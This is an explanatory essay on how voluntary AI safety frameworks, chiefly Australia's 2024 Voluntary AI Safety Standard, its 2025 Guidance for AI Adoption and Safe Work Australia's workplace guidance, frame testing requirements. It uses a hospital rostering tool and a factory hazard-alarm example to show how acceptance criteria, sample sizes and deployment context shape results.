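# Testing requirements in voluntary AI safety frameworks, and how to make them depend on context

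## What a testing requirement says, and what can vary with context

A voluntary AI safety framework is published guidance on how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. It creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. The governments of Australia, the United States and Singapore have each issued such guidance, and workplace safety bodies publish advice on AI as a hazard at work. Most of this guidance includes a testing requirement, a clause directing someone to test an AI system. Some laws also contain such clauses, which are then legally binding. The clauses tend to be short, and their wording matters a great deal.

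A drafter who wants companies to test their AI could write "test before deployment", "show that fewer than 1 in 100 outputs are wrong", or "run this named test".

"Test before deployment" is a management-based rule, which requires a planning process and leaves the organisation to decide what goes into it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave the approach its name in *Management-Based Regulation*, after looking at food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. "Show that fewer than 1 in 100 outputs are wrong" is performance-based, because it fixes a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. "Run this named test" is prescriptive, because it fixes an action. Rules often mix these types. For example, a law can name a test and set a pass mark for it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think management-based rules suit general-purpose AI best, since nobody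 can list all its uses in advance, but they accept that an AI-assisted braking system could be given the same test as any other brakes.

### Six questions to ask of any requirement

Whoever has to carry out a test needs answers to six practical questions, and the three wordings settle different ones.

| Question | "Test before deployment" | "Show that fewer than 1 in 100 outputs are wrong" | "Run this named test" |
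|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Open | Open | Open, unless the test specifies a tester |
| What do they test? | Open | The outputs | Whatever the test covers |
| Against which acceptance criterion? | Open | An error rate below 1% | Open, unless the test has a pass mark |
| How much testing is enough? | Open | Open | Usually fixed by the test |
| When do they repeat it? | Open after the first use | Open | Open |
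| Who checks the result? | Open | Open | Open |

Testing usually falls to the developer, which builds an AI model or system, or to the deployer, which puts it to use. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) defines a company that uses an AI system to provide a product or service as a deployer, even if it uses the system only internally. One organisation can be both, and a deployer that customises a product heavily may become a developer. A developer can run thousands of tests on a model but seldom knows the workplace where it will be used, while the deployer knows the workplace but often cannot see the training data. If a clause addresses "organisations" without specifying which role it means, each can assume that the other has done the testing.

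An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition, set before testing, that a system must meet before anyone uses it. A company that picks its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. The criterion must also define what counts as an error. For example, applying "fewer than 1 in 100 wrong" to shift schedules requires a rule for whether a late shift for a worker who asked for an early one is wrong or merely unwelcome.

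Even an exact criterion leaves the amount of testing open. Say a company checks 100 outputs and finds no errors. A tool that is wrong exactly 1 time in 100 would still produce a clean run of that length with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To get that probability below 5%, the company needs $0.99^n < 0.05$, which works out at 299 outputs, all of them correct. A plan that tolerates one error needs 473. (The sums assume that errors are independent and that the sample resembles the work the tool will actually do. The second assumption is the one that context tends to break.)

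Testing requirements can call for repeated tests because both models and workplaces change. A memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, quoted by Coglianese and Crum, called on federal agencies to test their AI in real-world conditions at least once a year, and again after significant changes to the AI or the context of its use. The memorandum followed a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. Published research is a poor substitute for retesting. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the newest model in each study was, on average, about four months old at publication in early 2023 and about eighteen months old by the second quarter of 2026. A hospital that relies on such studies may well be reading about a model that its supplier has already replaced.

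The result could be checked by the team that ran the test, another team in the same company, a paid auditor or a regulator. In 2018 a self-driving car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more night-time testing. That is speculation about a single crash, but it illustrates the purpose of a second reviewer.

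### Kinds of test

Suppose a hospital buys a rostering tool. A language model reads requests from staff, other software combines them with the staff database and the rules on rest breaks, and a ward manager approves the resulting roster.

A model test covers only the trained model. A tester might give it 500 written leave requests and count how often it reads the dates correctly. A system test covers the whole product, including its data, interface and safeguards, so the tester might load last winter's staffing records and look for any nurse whose shifts fall too close together. In a field test, real users work with the product in near-normal conditions. Managers on two wards could use the tool for a month while someone records which bad rosters they catch and which they approve.

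Red teaming means trying to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by typing a request that gets the tool to reveal why a colleague is on sick leave. Monitoring continues after deployment. The hospital counts shift swaps, complaints and overtime every week and investigates when they rise.

Official documents do not use these names consistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a testing programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests an application, and field testing investigates how people engage with AI in regular use. But ARIA's "model testing" sends a fixed set of prompts to a finished application, so it also tests the system around the model. The glossary that NIST (2025) published with the pilot's results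 defines red teaming as testing whether an application keeps to its limits on what it may reveal or withhold. The Australian Government defines it as a simulated attack that assesses the security of a system and of the organisation behind it. A supplier could therefore truthfully report red teaming in NIST's sense without having done the security assessment expected by a customer who uses the Australian definition.

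### Why a model can pass in one setting and fail in another

The Australian Government describes testing as running a model or system "across a set of appropriately selected test cases". Which cases are appropriate depends on context. NIST, following an international usability standard, defines context as the combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings in which people use a system. Makers of automated cars already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a car is meant to operate, and test results count only within those conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) extends this principle to every deployed AI system, treating the conditions as part of any claim about the system and requiring more evidence for a wider claim.

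Inputs are the most obvious thing to change. Our imaginary rostering model might read tidy requests perfectly but misread the text messages that staff send at midnight. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on medical scenarios written both as exam-style questions and as the kind of message a patient might write. The combined score was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages. Here the more natural format made the models look better, so an artificial test can understate a model's performance as well as overstate it.

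Users change results even more. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to handle as if they had come up at home. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

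The researchers then read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In other cases, the model suggested the right condition but the user did not accept it. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor a rerun with a language model playing the patient predicted these failures. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing information, so I would not assume the gap is the same size in products on sale today.

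The cause of the gap is harder to dismiss, because a test of the model alone doesn't include a user who might leave things out.

Users also differ in whether they can correct a model's mistakes. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that an accomplished lawyer should notice when a language model invents a court case, while a prisoner representing himself probably will not. They use a restaurant example to show that the stakes can change while the model stays the same. Mistakes do little damage when the model takes orders and passes them to the kitchen. If the restaurant lets the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies, an error rate that was acceptable for orders could lead to someone's death.

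Human review is the last safeguard, and it varies between deployers. The Australian Government rates a chatbot as low risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when a staff member can monitor it. The risk grows if the chatbot runs day and night without oversight and answers harder questions. But having a person present is not enough. The car in the Arizona crash had a human driver who was supposed to take over if the system failed, and she was allegedly watching television on her phone.

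The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review of the science, also concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines the gap between good benchmark scores and practical usefulness in 28 deployments across education, healthcare and software engineering. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that the problem extends beyond medicine but not how common it is.

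### What "voluntary" means in practice

Nobody can fine an organisation merely for ignoring voluntary guidance. In *The legal landscape for AI in Australia*, the Australian Government states that its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of ten "guardrails", does not seek to create new legal obligations. The same page lists laws that apply anyway. An organisation may be negligent if it fails to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to people to whom it owes a duty of care. A manufacturer may be liable for a safety defect, including a defect in how it tested the system.

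These duties apply whether or not anyone has read the guidance. But a court deciding what steps were reasonable may treat a government document that recommends testing as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. That evidence would not settle the case, because a company could follow the guidance and still be careless, or ignore it and show that its own precautions were just as good. It is uncertain how much weight Australian courts will give to AI guidance. If the only guidance is "test before deployment", the two sides would have to argue, after the harm has happened, about how much testing was reasonable, what should have been tested and by whom.

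A regulator can make similar use of it. Australian work health and safety law requires a business to do all that is "reasonably practicable" to prevent or minimise risks to workers. In *AI and Australian law*, the Australian Government gives the example of a warehouse system that monitors how workers and machinery interact, where a wrong output could let a machine hit or crush someone. Suppliers of workplace software must also make it safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector checking whether either business did enough could reasonably ask why it skipped a test that the government recommends.

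Customers can make voluntary guidance binding most directly, by writing it into a contract. The Australian Government explains in its *Introduction to the standard* that the guardrails come with procurement guidance so that deployers can hold their suppliers to them by agreement. If a hospital's contract for a rostering tool includes a testing clause, a supplier that skips the test is in breach, even though the original document was voluntary.

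## Australia's national guidance: from ten guardrails to six practices

A hospital could take a testing clause for such a contract from either of two government documents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* in September 2024. It has ten guardrails aimed mainly at deployers, and the first nine closely follow mandatory guardrails that the government was proposing at the time. In October 2025 the government updated the standard with the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six "essential practices" and also addresses developers. Testing is guardrail 4 in the standard and practice 5 in the guidance.

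The Australian Government says the detailed version of the guidance "incorporates all VAISS practices" (VAISS is the 2024 standard). For testing, the guidance keeps the broad steps but omits many of the standard's instructions for carrying them out.

### Guardrail 4, step by step

Guardrail 4 starts from a list of possible harms, which the organisation draws up by assessing risks and consulting the people the system will affect. Under clause 4.2.1 of *The 10 guardrails*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the organisation then writes acceptance criteria that should keep each harm under adequate control. Every criterion must be measurable and address at least one of the harms. The organisation also states the threshold or condition at which it regards the harm as controlled. It records all of this in an "acceptance criteria registry", with its reasons for choosing each criterion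 and for thinking it strict enough.

In the hospital rostering example, nurses might worry about short breaks between shifts. The criterion might then be that no roster built from last winter's records gives a nurse less than ten hours' rest. The registry would record why the hospital chose ten hours and why one winter of records was enough. A union or an inspector could dispute either reason, but would find it hard to dispute a bare statement that the system passed. If nobody thought to list short breaks as a harm, though, there would be no criterion for them and probably no test.

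In effect, guardrail 4 is a management-based rule that makes each organisation write a performance-based rule for itself. The government sets no pass marks, though it suggests using industry benchmarks where they fit.

Under clause 4.3.1, the test plan has to cover every criterion and set out the methods, tools, metrics and responsibilities. It includes model tests and system tests. For general-purpose systems, such as those built on large language models, it also includes red teaming or other adversarial testing.

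The test data has to represent how the organisation will use the system and be new to the model. A model can reproduce answers from its training data and still fail on new cases, so testing it on that data overstates its performance. Deployers may struggle to confirm that test data is new because they often cannot see the training data. The hospital could avoid this problem by testing on leave requests that staff wrote after the supplier finished training the model.

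The plan also has to allow for several acceptable outputs. A ward may have dozens of workable rosters for the same week, so a tester who compares the tool's roster with the one a manager used would count good rosters as errors.

After testing, the organisation writes a report with the result of each test case, the causes of any failures and the recommended fixes, noting which fixes should come before deployment (4.3.2). The person accountable for the system then authorises its use, after a review to ensure it meets all the criteria (4.3.3). To go ahead despite a failure, an organisation would have to change the criterion, and under clause 4.2.3 the registry would record the change.

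Once the system is in use, the organisation continues to monitor it against the same criteria (4.4.1). The organisation also decides whether the risk justifies regular audits and documents that decision (4.5.1). The audit schedule depends on how complex and critical the system is and how fast it changes. Auditors need enough independence and expertise to be impartial, and the development team should not lead the audit.

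That answers, at least in outline, five of the six practical questions about any testing requirement, but leaves open how much testing to do.

### A worked example: hazard alarms in a factory

The standard includes four examples of use, the most detailed of which concerns a fictional manufacturer, ManufaxCo. The company has built SafeZone, a system that uses cameras to monitor factory floors for spills, obstructions and people entering dangerous areas. It alerts staff and responds to spoken commands. A missed hazard could lead to an accident, and a false alarm stops work unnecessarily.

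ManufaxCo's risk assessment raises concerns about reliability, fairness and privacy, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that a real list would be longer. The company sets these criteria, among others:

| Concern | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | SafeZone detects more than 90% of hazards |
| False alarms | Fewer than 30% of alarms are false |
| Blocked cameras | An alarm sounds if something significantly obstructs a camera for more than 20 seconds |
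| Breakdowns | The system runs at least 99.5% of the time over three months |
| Ease of use | At least 80% of staff rate the interface as easy to use |
| Fairness | Voice control is at least 90% accurate across accents and dialects |
| Privacy | The system passes a privacy audit |

Real hazards are rare, so the testers stage them. They measure false alarms on ordinary footage from a small pilot in which people oversee everything SafeZone does. They also block cameras, hide hazards behind equipment, try voice commands near running machinery and watch how employees use the system.

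Measuring false alarms in a pilot is the right choice because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common hazards are. Suppose SafeZone catches 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe video clips. In a laboratory test with 500 hazards and 500 safe clips, it would raise 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be false. On a factory floor with 10 hazards in 10,000 clips, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 92% would be false. The same system would be well within ManufaxCo's 30% limit in the laboratory but far above it on the factory floor.

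In the example, the pilot produces too many false alarms. The developers find that the lighting, camera angles, wall colours and equipment in the pilot plant differ from those in the training data, so they collect new data and test again. Workers also report that voice control often misunderstands them, particularly those from multicultural backgrounds, so ManufaxCo switches to another supplier's voice model.

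The criteria leave a good deal open, although they look precise. The example does not give the number of hazards to stage, for instance. By the same calculation as for the 1-in-100 error rate, ManufaxCo would need to stage at least 29 hazards for a system with a true detection rate of only 90% to have less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

A single detection rate can also hide the most dangerous failures. If the testers stage 60 spills, 30 obstructions and 10 people walking into dangerous areas, SafeZone could miss 8 of the 10 people, catch everything else and still pass with 92%. A separate threshold for each type of hazard would prevent this, and clause 4.2.1 arguably calls for one, since it ties the criteria to individual harms. The fairness criterion has the same weakness if "across accents" means an average.

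After the launch, new machinery and materials arrive, SafeZone fails to recognise the hazards they bring, and staff report several near misses. The developers retrain and retest the model. Before the final roll-out, a separate technical team inside the company reviews the design and recommends moving cameras to reduce blind spots.

The ManufaxCo example is the best guide to how much detail the drafters expected. The company is fictional, however, so its success is not evidence that guardrail 4 works.

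Another example shows what an organisation can do with a bad test result. A head of sales tries out a customer chatbot with a planned discount and finds that the chatbot fails the agreed fairness measure. She keeps it for internal use, to help customer service staff find company documents. That seems sensible, although searching for documents is a different task and needs its own criteria.

In the other, a retailer considers a facial recognition system with a claimed accuracy of 99%. With an estimated 300 people a day across its stores, that could mean three wrong identifications daily. Staff ask the supplier whether the figure holds for everyone and learn that accuracy drops to 95% for particular racial groups, five times the error rate. The retailer decides not to buy the system without running a test of its own.

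### Practice 5 of the newer guidance

The *Guidance for AI Adoption* has a short version, *Foundations*, for organisations that are just starting with AI, and a detailed version for governance professionals and technical experts. The detailed version should contain everything from the 2024 standard.

Under the guidance, an organisation sets and communicates clear acceptance criteria and test methods, which should "reflect the intended use, context and potential risks" (5.1.2). It then tests the system before deployment. Someone has to review and approve the methods and results (5.1.1), and the organisation documents the tests well enough to support an outside audit (5.1.3). The accountable person then authorises deployment in writing, giving reasons based on the results (5.1.5).

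Clause 5.1.4 covers tests that a supplier has already run. Like the 2024 standard, it has the deployer ask for the methods and results, but it improves on that standard by also requiring the deployer to make sure they align with its own acceptance criteria. If the supplier of the rostering tool only measured how accurately the model reads dates, its results cannot show whether nurses get ten hours' rest. A hospital following 5.1.4 should notice the gap and either ask for another test or run one itself.

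Once the system is running, the organisation tracks performance metrics relevant to the risks it has identified, prepares responses to foreseeable problems and holds regular reviews with stakeholders and experts (5.2).

Practice 5.3 covers additional testing "proportionate to risk" and has three parts. Developers of general-purpose AI carry out safety evaluations that become more demanding as their models become more capable, for example by checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons (5.3.1). Organisations arrange an independent review, internal or external, of the testing for general-purpose systems and for uses that need "enhanced practices" (5.3.2). They also decide whether the level of risk warrants regular audits (5.3.3).

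Here is how the two documents compare on each step:

| Step | Standard (2024) | Guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable, linked to harms, with thresholds (4.2.1) | Clear, and reflecting use, context and risk (5.1.2) |
| Written reasons | For each criterion (4.2.1) | For the decision to deploy (5.1.5) |
| Object of the test | Model and system (4.3.1) | Model "and/or" system, for developers (4.2.6); otherwise open |
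| Test data | Representative, and not used in training (4.3.1) | Open |
| Red teaming | For all general-purpose systems (4.3.1) | One example of an evaluation for developers of general-purpose AI (5.3.1) |
| Test report | Six listed items (4.3.2) | Clear documentation (5.1.3) |
| Sign-off | Once the system meets all criteria (4.3.3) | Based on test results (5.1.5) |
| Monitoring | Against the acceptance criteria (4.4.1) | Against metrics relevant to the risks (5.2.1) |
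| Supplier's results | Request them (9.2.5) | Request them and check that they fit your criteria (5.1.4) |
| Independent checks | Audits if the risk warrants them, not led by developers (4.5.1) | Review of testing for general-purpose systems and higher-risk uses (5.3.2); audits if the risk warrants them (5.3.3) |

### What happened to the missing instructions

The government published a conversion table that matches each clause of the 2024 standard with its successor. Clause 5.1.2 replaces clauses 4.2.1, 4.2.2 and 4.3.1, which cover the acceptance criteria and the test plan, and reduces their instructions from about 260 words to 27.

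The six practices dropped the earlier reference to thresholds. The word now appears only in the glossary, which defines a "risk threshold" as a value that triggers a response. A criterion can be fairly clear without implying a threshold. For example, "rosters should give nurses adequate rest" is fairly clear and reflects the intended use, but it would not have met the 2024 wording because it offers nothing to measure. An experienced tester would probably set a threshold anyway.

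The new guidance also drops the registry, which held the reasons for each pass mark. Organisations still enter their acceptance criteria and test results in a general AI register, but the 2024 standard already called for that separately (clause 9.1.1), and the register does not replace the record of reasons. The closest equivalent in the new guidance is the accountable person's written rationale for deployment, which comes after the test results are known. A manager who writes no justification until then can simply explain why whatever score the system got was good enough.

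The 2025 guidance also no longer includes an instruction to keep test data separate from training data. Organisations do have to document both sets, so an auditor who compared the records might spot an overlap. The timing of the change is odd, because the 2025 guidance added developers, who can check the training data. The 2024 standard focused on deployers, many of whom could not have done so.

The government says it "removed redundant language" after consulting industry, but the detail it removed was redundant only for readers who already knew how to test an AI system. Most of the businesses it heard from wanted shorter and more practical guidance, especially for small and medium-sized companies. That is a good reason to publish *Foundations*, but a weaker reason to cut detail from the version for technical experts, some of whom had told the government that they valued the 2024 standard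 as a framework for comparing practices.

Some entries in the conversion table point to passages that are not in the October 2025 document. Clause 4.4.4, on making sure that complaints can lead to redress, points to a nonexistent clause 2.3.4, although the same instruction appears at 2.2.4. Two clauses on record keeping point to a missing part of the introduction. These references look like leftovers from an earlier draft.

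Although *Foundations* is the shorter version, it asks for more than the detailed one in two places. It tells readers to stress-test their systems to make sure the controls hold up "even when someone deliberately tries to break or bypass them". This applies to deployers too, whereas the detailed version mentions red teaming only for developers of general-purpose AI. *Foundations* also suggests that a third party test higher-risk uses before deployment, after significant changes and at regular intervals. The detailed version asks only for a review of the testing, which colleagues from another team could carry out, and gives no timetable for it.

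*Foundations* gives little guidance on the basic test, though. It tells a business to consider how it wants to use the system and then "decide how you might test" it.

### The 2026 reissues

The Australian Government has reissued the detailed guidance at least twice without restoring the lost instructions. The May 2026 and July editions have the same six practices and still carry the date October 2025. The July edition keeps the wording of practice 5 and the faulty entries in the conversion table. It also misnumbers part of practice 4, so the clause on developers' internal testing is 4.1.7 there and 4.2.6 on the website. Anyone who cites these clauses in a contract should quote the words as well as the number.

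The web version has changed slightly more. Its clauses on testing and monitoring are the same, but the Australian Government has added links to cybersecurity and privacy advice, along with a reminder to keep clear records of testing, incidents and monitoring. The reminder partly replaces the missing passage on record keeping.

Under the website's guidance, organisations also do not need to do everything at once. In 2024, the government took complete adoption to mean all ten guardrails. The National AI Centre, the government body that wrote both documents, now presents the six practices in *Essential AI practices* as the government's guidance for responsible AI use.

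### How context enters

Practice 5 relies on the organisation to work out what its context requires. To help, the guidance describes six attributes of an AI system that can raise its risk, with twelve yes/no questions. (The 2024 standard had five attributes and ten questions.) A "yes" indicates higher risk. For the hospital's rostering tool, the answers might look like this:

| Attribute | One of its questions, shortened | Rostering tool |
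|---|---|---|
| Technical architecture | Is the way it works opaque to users or to the people it affects? | Yes, it uses a language model |
| Purpose | Does it have a legal or significant effect on anyone? | Yes, on working hours and pay |
| Context | Does it affect people with extra legal protection, such as children? | Probably not |
| Data | Does it use personal or sensitive information? | Yes, including sick leave |
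| Level of autonomy | Does it decide without meaningful human oversight? | No, if the ward manager really checks the rosters |
| System design | Can people easily adapt it to other purposes? | Depends on the interface |

The hospital now knows that its tool carries some extra risk, but not whether to run a field test, how many rosters to check or how many bad ones it can accept, because none of the answers leads to a particular test or amount of testing. Two systems with identical answers can also need very different tests. A nursing home's fall alarm and a program that screens loan applications might both get a "yes" for data and purpose, but the alarm needs to be tested with staged falls, and the loan program needs a comparison of its decisions between groups of applicants.

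The "context" attribute is also rather narrow. Its two questions concern legally protected people and public spaces. None of the six attributes has a question specifically about users' skill, which made a large difference in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) is a separate tool with seven similar questions, for use before an organisation spends money on a project. The questions cover personal information, free-ranging conversation with users, autonomous action at scale, vulnerable people, regulated areas, harm that is hard to reverse, and systems with many purposes. Anyone who answers "yes" to any question should consult senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning. According to the accompanying web page, which has the same title, there are "no scores or automatic outcomes".

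The screening works poorly even on the Centre's own example of a lower-risk use, a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings. Such a chatbot normally needs a customer's name and phone number, so the answer to the question about personal information is "yes". If it uses a general-purpose language model, the answer to the question about multiple purposes may also be "yes". The restaurant would then refer the chatbot to its senior leadership, just as a company would if its AI decided on complaints and refunds, which is the Centre's example of a use that needs more attention. Organisations may adjust the questions to suit their work, and a committee could approve the booking chatbot quickly, but the screening answers would not help it tell the two uses apart.

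The guidance links testing to risk only in clause 5.3.2, which calls for an independent review of the testing if an organisation's own screening marks a use as needing enhanced practices. But the same clause also covers every general-purpose system, whatever its use. In *Foundations*, the government distinguishes between a business that writes marketing emails with ChatGPT and one that judges job applicants with it. Read literally, clause 5.3.2 calls for the same independent review for both uses.

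Leaving the link between risk and tests loose is defensible, because the guidance has to serve banks, farms and hospitals, and a fixed list of tests would suit some of them badly and soon go out of date. The drawback is that organisations without testing expertise have to work out for themselves which tests fit their risks.

### More specific clauses for federal agencies

The federal government has written more detailed testing clauses for its own agencies. In July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which leads the government's digital policy, released a technical standard for AI and encouraged agencies to begin applying it. The standard consists of statements of what an agency needs to do, each with criteria marked as required or recommended.

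The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* describes two ways to test systems that have no single right answer. The first, baseline testing, compares the AI system with whatever did the job before, including a manual process. The hospital could rebuild last winter's rosters with the new tool and count the short breaks in both sets. If the ward managers' rosters had 12 and the tool's had 3, the hospital would have evidence that the tool does better on this measure, even without an agreed pass mark.

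The second way is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, if the tester rewords a nurse's leave request without altering the dates, the tool should still give her the same days off. If the tester adds a day to the request, the roster should reflect that. Neither check needs a model answer, only a rule about how the two outputs should relate. The 2024 standard told organisations to allow for multiple acceptable outputs but did not explain how, and the 2025 guidance omits the subject.

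Criterion 93 of Statement 26 also recommends that agencies define how they will measure test coverage, meaning how much of the system's behaviour the tests reach. Neither national document for industry has an equivalent. But each agency chooses its own measure, so it could define coverage in a way that is easy to achieve.

A second clause, Criterion 100 in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, is closer to a prescriptive rule. The tester verifies that the system logs warnings and errors, as well as relevant changes, including who made them, when, and in which version. Two testers working separately would probably agree on whether a system passes. Under clause 5.2.1 of the industry guidance, by contrast, an organisation tracks "key performance metrics and indicators relevant to the identified risks" and has to decide for itself what those are.

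Log tests are easy to specify because most systems need similar logs. An equally firm clause on whether rosters are fair is much harder to write, because the answer depends on the ward. On such questions, the technical standard's advantage is its methods, which a private company could borrow. The Australian Government Architecture's *AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes itself as a complement to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, and there is now an addendum for AI agents.

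### Uptake

There is little evidence on how many organisations follow any of this. In the guidance, the Australian Government cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey of organisations across different sectors published in August 2025. It found that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. It placed 12% of organisations in its top category, "Leading". The government describes this as "up 4%" on 2024, which presumably means four percentage points, from 8%.

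The gap between 78% and 29% is large enough to take seriously, though the government quotes the figures without giving the sample size, selection method or question wording. Unlike agreeing with an ethical statement, testing takes staff and money. Confidence in responsible AI also fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, and the government reports that smaller organisations find the more resource-intensive practices difficult.

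These figures do not show whether the longer or the shorter text works better. The survey came out two months before the new guidance, so it could not have measured the guidance's effect. It also covers responsible AI practices in general, so an organisation might count among the 29% without ever having written an acceptance criterion. The published percentages do not separate organisations that test their systems from those that have only adopted a policy.

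## Workplace safety: Safe Work Australia's guidance and the New South Wales law

Australian employers have a legal duty to deal with AI that could hurt their workers, whether or not they have read the national guidance. Australia's work health and safety (WHS) laws cover hazards of every kind, including software. Safe Work Australia, the national body that drafts the "model" WHS laws, published guidance in July 2026 on how they apply to AI and other digital technologies. It is not a regulator, and its model laws are binding only where a parliament has enacted them. Every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria has enacted them, with local changes.

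The guidance creates no duties of its own, so it counts as voluntary. But Safe Work Australia uses "must" when it is describing a law that a regulator can enforce, and "might consider" when it is only making a suggestion. Both categories include ways of checking an AI system.

### Four steps, none of them an AI test

Safe Work Australia says the process for managing AI risks "remains the same as for any workplace hazard". Together with workers and their representatives, a business identifies the hazards, assesses the risks if it doesn't already know them, controls them, and then monitors and reviews the controls.

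Suppose a hospital takes its rostering tool through these steps. Safe Work Australia gives thirteen groups of example hazards to start from, including malfunctioning security gates, unfair surveillance, and algorithms that allocate work without considering reasonable breaks. The nurses would probably add others. The hospital would then judge how likely the tool is to produce an exhausting run of shifts, and how seriously a tired nurse could be hurt driving home. It has to eliminate the risk or, if that isn't reasonably practicable, minimise it, perhaps by blocking any roster with too little rest. It would then check that the block works.

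The page on managing these risks prescribes no AI test, and it has no test cases, error rates or red teaming. The closest item is a suggested control in the "might consider" list, "human oversight and audits to ensure technology is working as planned". "As planned" is also a weak standard, because an auditor who checked only that would pass a warehouse system that sets a punishing pace if its designers intended that pace.

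Another suggested control is rostering software that warns when work is likely to cause fatigue. But Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) warns that people who rely solely on technology to detect fatigue may miss it. A hospital that adopts this software therefore has a second system to check. It could ask nurses to note every shift on which they struggled to stay awake. If the software had flagged only 30 of 50 such shifts, it missed 40% and should not be the hospital's main protection.

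Reviewing the controls is compulsory. A business has to do it regularly and also whenever one of five things happens:

- a control isn't working well enough;
- a change is coming, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks the control may not handle;
- someone identifies a new hazard;
- consultation with workers shows that a review is necessary;
- a health and safety representative, whom the workers elect, reasonably believes that one of these has happened without an adequate review and asks for one.

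The rule on updates suits AI well, since a supplier can replace a model overnight. The July fact sheet gives the example of an update that accidentally disables sensors or alarms. A factory could guard against that by first setting off every alarm on a test copy of the new version. But Safe Work Australia acknowledges that software providers sometimes "push" updates themselves, so an employer may learn of a change only after it happens. To review changes beforehand, the employer would need a contract that gives it advance notice, or a way to delay updates.

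Here is how the guidance answers the six practical questions:

| Question | Answer in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Who tests? | The business using the system manages the risk, and designers have duties of their own |
| What do they test? | Open, though reviews cover the control measures |
| Against which acceptance criterion? | The business has eliminated the risk, or minimised it so far as is reasonably practicable |
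| How much testing is enough? | Open |
| When do they repeat it? | Regularly, and on any of the five triggers |
| Who checks the result? | Open, though the business has to consult workers and a safety representative can demand a review |

The New South Wales law is more precise about repeat checks than the national guidance. It also lets someone outside management start one, which neither national document does.

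### A standard that already varies with context

"So far as is reasonably practicable" sounds like a loophole, but the model WHS Act defines it in some detail. Under section 18, it means what a person could reasonably have done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including:

- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
- how much harm it could do;
- what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and ways of dealing with it;
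- whether suitable ways of dealing with it are available;
- what those ways cost, and whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Cost comes last. The employer works out how serious the risk is and what could reduce it before asking about the price.

Suppose a supplier updates the software that helps warehouse forklifts detect pedestrians. A collision could kill someone, and it costs little to close an aisle for a morning and drive a forklift towards a dummy, so an employer would struggle to justify skipping that test. If the same supplier updates a tool for booking meeting rooms, a quick check is probably enough. The same legal standard applies to both updates, but it requires much more testing for the forklift software.

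The knowledge factor also makes ignorance a poor excuse. An employer may not know that its tool schedules night shifts back to back, but if an afternoon spent checking last month's rosters would have revealed it, a court could find that the employer ought to have known. What an employer ought to know grows over time. An official fact sheet has warned since July 2026 that updates can disable alarms, so a business that never checks for this will find it harder to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

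The weakness of the standard is that the employer has to guess how many rosters or staged collisions would satisfy a court, and may find out only after someone is hurt. A code of practice could reduce the guesswork. Under the model Act, a court can use an approved code as evidence of what is known about a risk and rely on it when deciding what was reasonably practicable. Queensland also requires businesses to follow an approved code or match its standard in another way.

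OHS Reps' *AI AND THE FUTURE OF WORK*, on a union website for safety representatives, reports that a federal parliamentary inquiry recommended such a code for AI. General codes already cover managing risks and psychosocial hazards (features of work that can harm mental health), but web guidance on AI does not have the same standing in court as these codes.

### The testing duty for designers and suppliers

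The model WHS Act contains a testing requirement, although Safe Work Australia's AI pages don't mention it. Under section 22, a business that designs "plant" for use at work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable. To do that, it must carry out or arrange "any calculations, analysis, testing or examination that may be necessary". Sections 23 to 25 extend the duty to manufacturers, importers and suppliers, though importers and suppliers may instead make sure somebody has already done the work.

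Suppliers must also pass on the test results, whereas the national guidance only calls for deployers to request them. If the Act covers the hospital's rostering tool, the supplier must give the hospital the results of any necessary safety tests and the conditions for using the tool safely.

It is unclear whether an AI tool counts as plant under the Act, which defines plant as including machinery, equipment, appliances, implements and tools, their components, and anything fitted or connected to them. Software that steers a warehouse robot is fairly clearly a component of a machine, and a hazard detector wired to factory cameras probably qualifies too. A rostering program on a website is harder to classify as plant. It is a tool in everyday English, but the other items listed are physical objects, and the definition does not mention software.

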